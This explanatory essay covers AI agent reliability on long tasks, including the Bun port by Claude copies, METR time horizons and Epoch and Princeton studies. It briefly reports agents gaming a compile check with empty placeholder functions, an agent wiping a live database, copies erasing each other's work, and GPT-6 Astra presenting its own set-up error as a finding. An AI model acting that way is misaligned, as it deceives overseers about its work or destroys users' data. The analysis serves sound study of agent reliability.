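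Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours working out how to translate each pattern in the old code, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. None of the translated code worked. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude divided among themselves.

Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found new code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Because the reviewers were the same model as the writer, they may have shared some of its blind spots.

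The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so it could test both versions in exactly the same way. On Linux, the suite made almost 1.4 million individual checks. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and confirmed that Claude had not skipped or deleted any tests.

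Sumner and the rest of the Bun team work for Anthropic, which has an interest in a good result, but some outside evidence suggests that the port works. In July 2026, Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and found the new version of Bun in it, along with the names of 563 Rust files.

The port therefore shows that agents can complete a job with an enormous number of required parts despite making thousands of mistakes, but not that they could have done so without the checks. Like the Towers of Hanoi, the job also came with a plan, since the old program showed what each part of the new one should do. Few companies that ask an agent to build something new will have a working version to compare it with, or a million checks ready to run.

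### Mistakes that pass the check

By the time of Sumner's account, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, but all of them had passed the compiler, the reviewers and the tests. In one, a temporary number that Claude had left in the code cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. In another, a line of code ran in the version developers use for testing but was missing from the version users receive.

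An agent can't repair an error its checks don't detect, and repeating a check won't help if it misses the same errors each time. In the migration, for example, a row count would miss the lost leading zeros.

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong results is more dangerous when an agent makes many attempts. Suppose it accepts every correct result and 1% of wrong ones. If the agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, the first result to pass has a 92% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 50% if the agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, and to 9% if it succeeds in one attempt in 1,000. A verifier that works well on easy tasks can mislead on hard ones, and more attempts don't improve these odds.

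Agents may also satisfy a check without doing what its designer wanted. When Sumner asked Claude to get all the code to compile, it replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Similarly, a proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement it proves is the one the mathematician had in mind.

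### Actions that can't be undone

Recovery also depends on whether the agent can undo its actions. About two minutes into the full translation, several copies of Claude working in the same folder started running commands that set aside or erased each other's unsaved changes. Sumner stopped the work and banned those commands. Little was lost, because the original program was safe and Claude could write the new files again. The agent that wiped a live database through Prisma noticed its mistake only after the data was gone.

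An action like this has to be checked before the agent takes it. Several copies of an agent can vote on a payment before any money moves, but they can't each make the payment and let a verifier choose the best result. Even retrying a payment that seems to have failed is risky. If the connection drops after the bank accepts the payment but before it sends confirmation, an agent that tries again may pay twice.

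A few irreversible steps can limit an agent's chance of completing a whole task. Suppose five of the migration's 40 steps are irreversible and the agent can repair any error in the other 35. If it is 99% reliable on each of the five, its chance of success is still only about 95%. Taking a majority vote among three copies of the agent before each of those steps would raise this to about 99.9% if their errors were independent, and would take ten extra calls. An engineer could instead approve the five commands, or make a backup so that they can be undone.

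### The price of checking

Some checks, such as comparing two row counts, take almost no effort, while others take more than the work itself. At Anthropic's standard prices, the Bun port would have cost about $165,000, including the first translation, review and fixes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so the expense was easy to justify. But the $165,000 doesn't include the years of work that had gone into the test suite.

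Checking an agent's work is hardest to justify when only an expert can do it. If a lawyer has to read every line of an agent's draft contract, the agent may save little time, and the lawyer may still miss something. Running the agent 20 times would give the lawyer 20 contracts to read.

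## Are agents catching up on long tasks?

In March 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. By November 2026, the best public models had reached 27 hours, or a little over three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report these figures for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase them tenfold in a year. Earlier, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

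The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to a company with a database to migrate, and it is much shorter. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours. The 80% horizon would be nearly nine hours if the hazard rate were constant (k = 1), and about four if the rate fell as tasks got longer (k = 0.6).

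METR warns that getting better at very long tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon, because the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve.

### How solid are the figures?

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had to rely on an expert's estimate for 29% of its earlier set of 228 tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

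At the end of November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* tested how much this matters. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in that average widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The largest change came from supposing that the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as people differ from one another. That moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

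The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace, an error that large would change the date when agents reach a given horizon by about four months.

The slope could be wrong, though, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then seem shorter than they are, and the newest models would get too little credit for completing them. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

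### When nobody can check the answer quickly

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It works well for code and mathematics because software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

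METR's new report includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models show signs of progress at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below" it. But Faisal notes that METR has too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

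METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Agents also do worse on everyday work than on METR's tests. OpenAI said so of its own models in November 2026, after looking at the tasks its employees give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR's trend. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons for this work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's trend implies horizons of roughly nine and six hours for the same models, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam inferred those longer horizons from the models' scores on other tests, so the ratios are rough, but an error in the human times is unlikely to explain a gap that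 large.

### Complete jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as it would an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back work of this standard from a person.

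The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A person might also set the limit too low, but so many missing answers would probably make them suspect the set-up.

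In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will understate progress.

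The Remote Labor Index shows much faster improvement. It gives agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, though the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%.

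According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, about 46% of the failures in the index's early results were finished work below a professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or malformed files. A single mistake can easily cause an incomplete or malformed file, but an agent could produce substandard work without getting any particular step wrong.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

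A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent that completes a task today will complete it again tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University studied this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general tasks from the GAIA test, such as finding information online and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

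The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time. From the results, it calculated twelve measures of four qualities:

- consistency, or how similar repeated attempts are in their results, actions and cost
- robustness, or how well the success rate holds up when tools fail or the wording changes
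- predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm that does

The measure of consistent results is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure is meant to be separate from accuracy, so a useless agent that fails every time gets a perfect score.

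Comparing two hypothetical agents that attempt the same 100 tasks eight times each shows why consistency matters. One has a 90% chance of success on every attempt. The other always completes 90 of the tasks and never completes the other ten.

| | 90% chance on every task | Always completes 90, never the other 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks completed at least once in eight attempts | 100 | 90 |
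| Tasks completed eight times out of eight | 43 | 90 |
| Consistency score | 0.64 | 1 |

The 43 comes from multiplying eight 0.9s together, the same arithmetic as for a chain of steps. A demonstration would favour the agent that can complete any of the tasks. A company might prefer the one that always fails the same ten, because it could give those ten to its staff and rely on the agent for the rest. Real agents fall between the two. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton team's online summary, reports that every model has a substantial gap between how often it succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time.

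Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the team reworded a request without changing its meaning.

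Recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but not reliably better at telling which attempts had failed. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its database migrations and reports 90% confidence in each one. Its overall estimate is accurate, but the company still has to check every database to find the failed migrations. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

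The study's overall score goes down when an agent takes a different route each time or its costs vary, even if it always gets the right result. The study used only two tests, with one set-up for each. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before those that now lead METR's and Epoch's tests. The evidence that agents don't succeed every time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have hardly improved.

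### How far away is 99%?

Suppose the database migration would take a skilled engineer eight hours. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would have an 81% chance of completing it if k = 1 and a 72% chance if k = 0.6, both below the 99% the company wants.

If k = 1, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent would then need a 50% horizon of about 552 hours, roughly 20 times the present 27 hours, to have a 99% horizon of eight hours. Reaching that would take 4.35 doublings, or about 16 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so the agent would need a 50% horizon of about 9,300 hours. That would take 8.4 doublings, or about 30 months at the same rate.

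| Success rate required | Horizon now, k = 1 | Time to reach 8 hours | Horizon now, k = 0.6 | Time to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | already there | 4.1 hours | 3 to 4 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 months | 84 seconds | 30 months |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 28 months | 2 seconds | 50 months |

These figures assume that horizons keep doubling at the same pace and that the curve keeps its shape. There is little evidence for either assumption at a 99% success rate, so the figures are not forecasts. METR has not measured 99% horizons, but expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons because those two have risen together. The projection also depends on horizons far longer than any test can check. A 50% horizon of 9,300 hours means an even chance of completing a task that would take one person more than four and a half years of full-time work.

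The pace could easily change. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to METR's results. The models fit past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the 16 months would become 30 months, and the 30 months would become 59. Progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of this acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research.

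Even short-range predictions have been difficult. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. By November the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours, close to the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

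The projection also applies only to tasks like METR's. If agents' horizons on everyday work are 33 times shorter, as Naam estimates for OpenAI, they are about five doublings behind. That would add 18 months to each date, even if these horizons grew at the same pace as those on METR's tasks. Naam finds that they grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

### Will falling error rates be enough?

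Some researchers expect agents to become dependable simply by making fewer errors. Sinha and colleagues showed that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. That growth is the best evidence for this view. If the hazard rate is constant, an increase in the horizon from one hour to 27 means that agents fail 1/27 as often per hour of human work.

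People also fail at long tasks, so an agent may not need a 99% success rate to replace a person. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's trend probably understates progress towards human level, because the trend requires the same success rate at every task length. On METR's earlier tasks, people succeeded only about half the time when a task took an hour and a half. But many of those people were new to the problem, and a company would expect more from an engineer who knows its database.

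In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability will hold agents back unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. They cite two years of small gains and the fact that larger models are not always more consistent. They accept that reliability would stop mattering if agents were accurate enough. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put the accuracy needed at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it.

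They also expect each tenfold cut in the failure rate to be about as hard as the one before, but that alone doesn't make slow progress likely. At the current pace measured by METR, cutting the failure rate on eight-hour tasks tenfold would take about 12 months if k = 1 and about 20 months if k = 0.6. Agents would reach a 99.999% success rate on those tasks in roughly four to eight years. The optimists could accept the same rule, so the disagreement is over whether the present pace will last and whether it applies to tasks without checkable answers.

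The Princeton measures can't fully separate reliability from accuracy either. For example, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task will score at least 0.96 for consistency of results. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the measured trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect the trend to do so.

Even an agent with a very long horizon might fail where a person wouldn't. METR describes AI abilities as "jagged" compared with people's and expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it. On about a third of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 failed every attempt, so running it again would not have helped. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its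 failed runs is a more recent example.

Some of these weaknesses do disappear, as the chart-making task at Epoch shows. An unusual pattern of failures would also matter less if the company knew where to expect them. The Princeton results are discouraging on this point, because on GAIA some of the newest models had become worse at telling their failures from their successes. An agent that completed 95% of its migrations but flagged no failures would leave the company with one bad database in 20 that it didn't know about, while an agent that completed only 80% but correctly flagged every failure would leave it with none.
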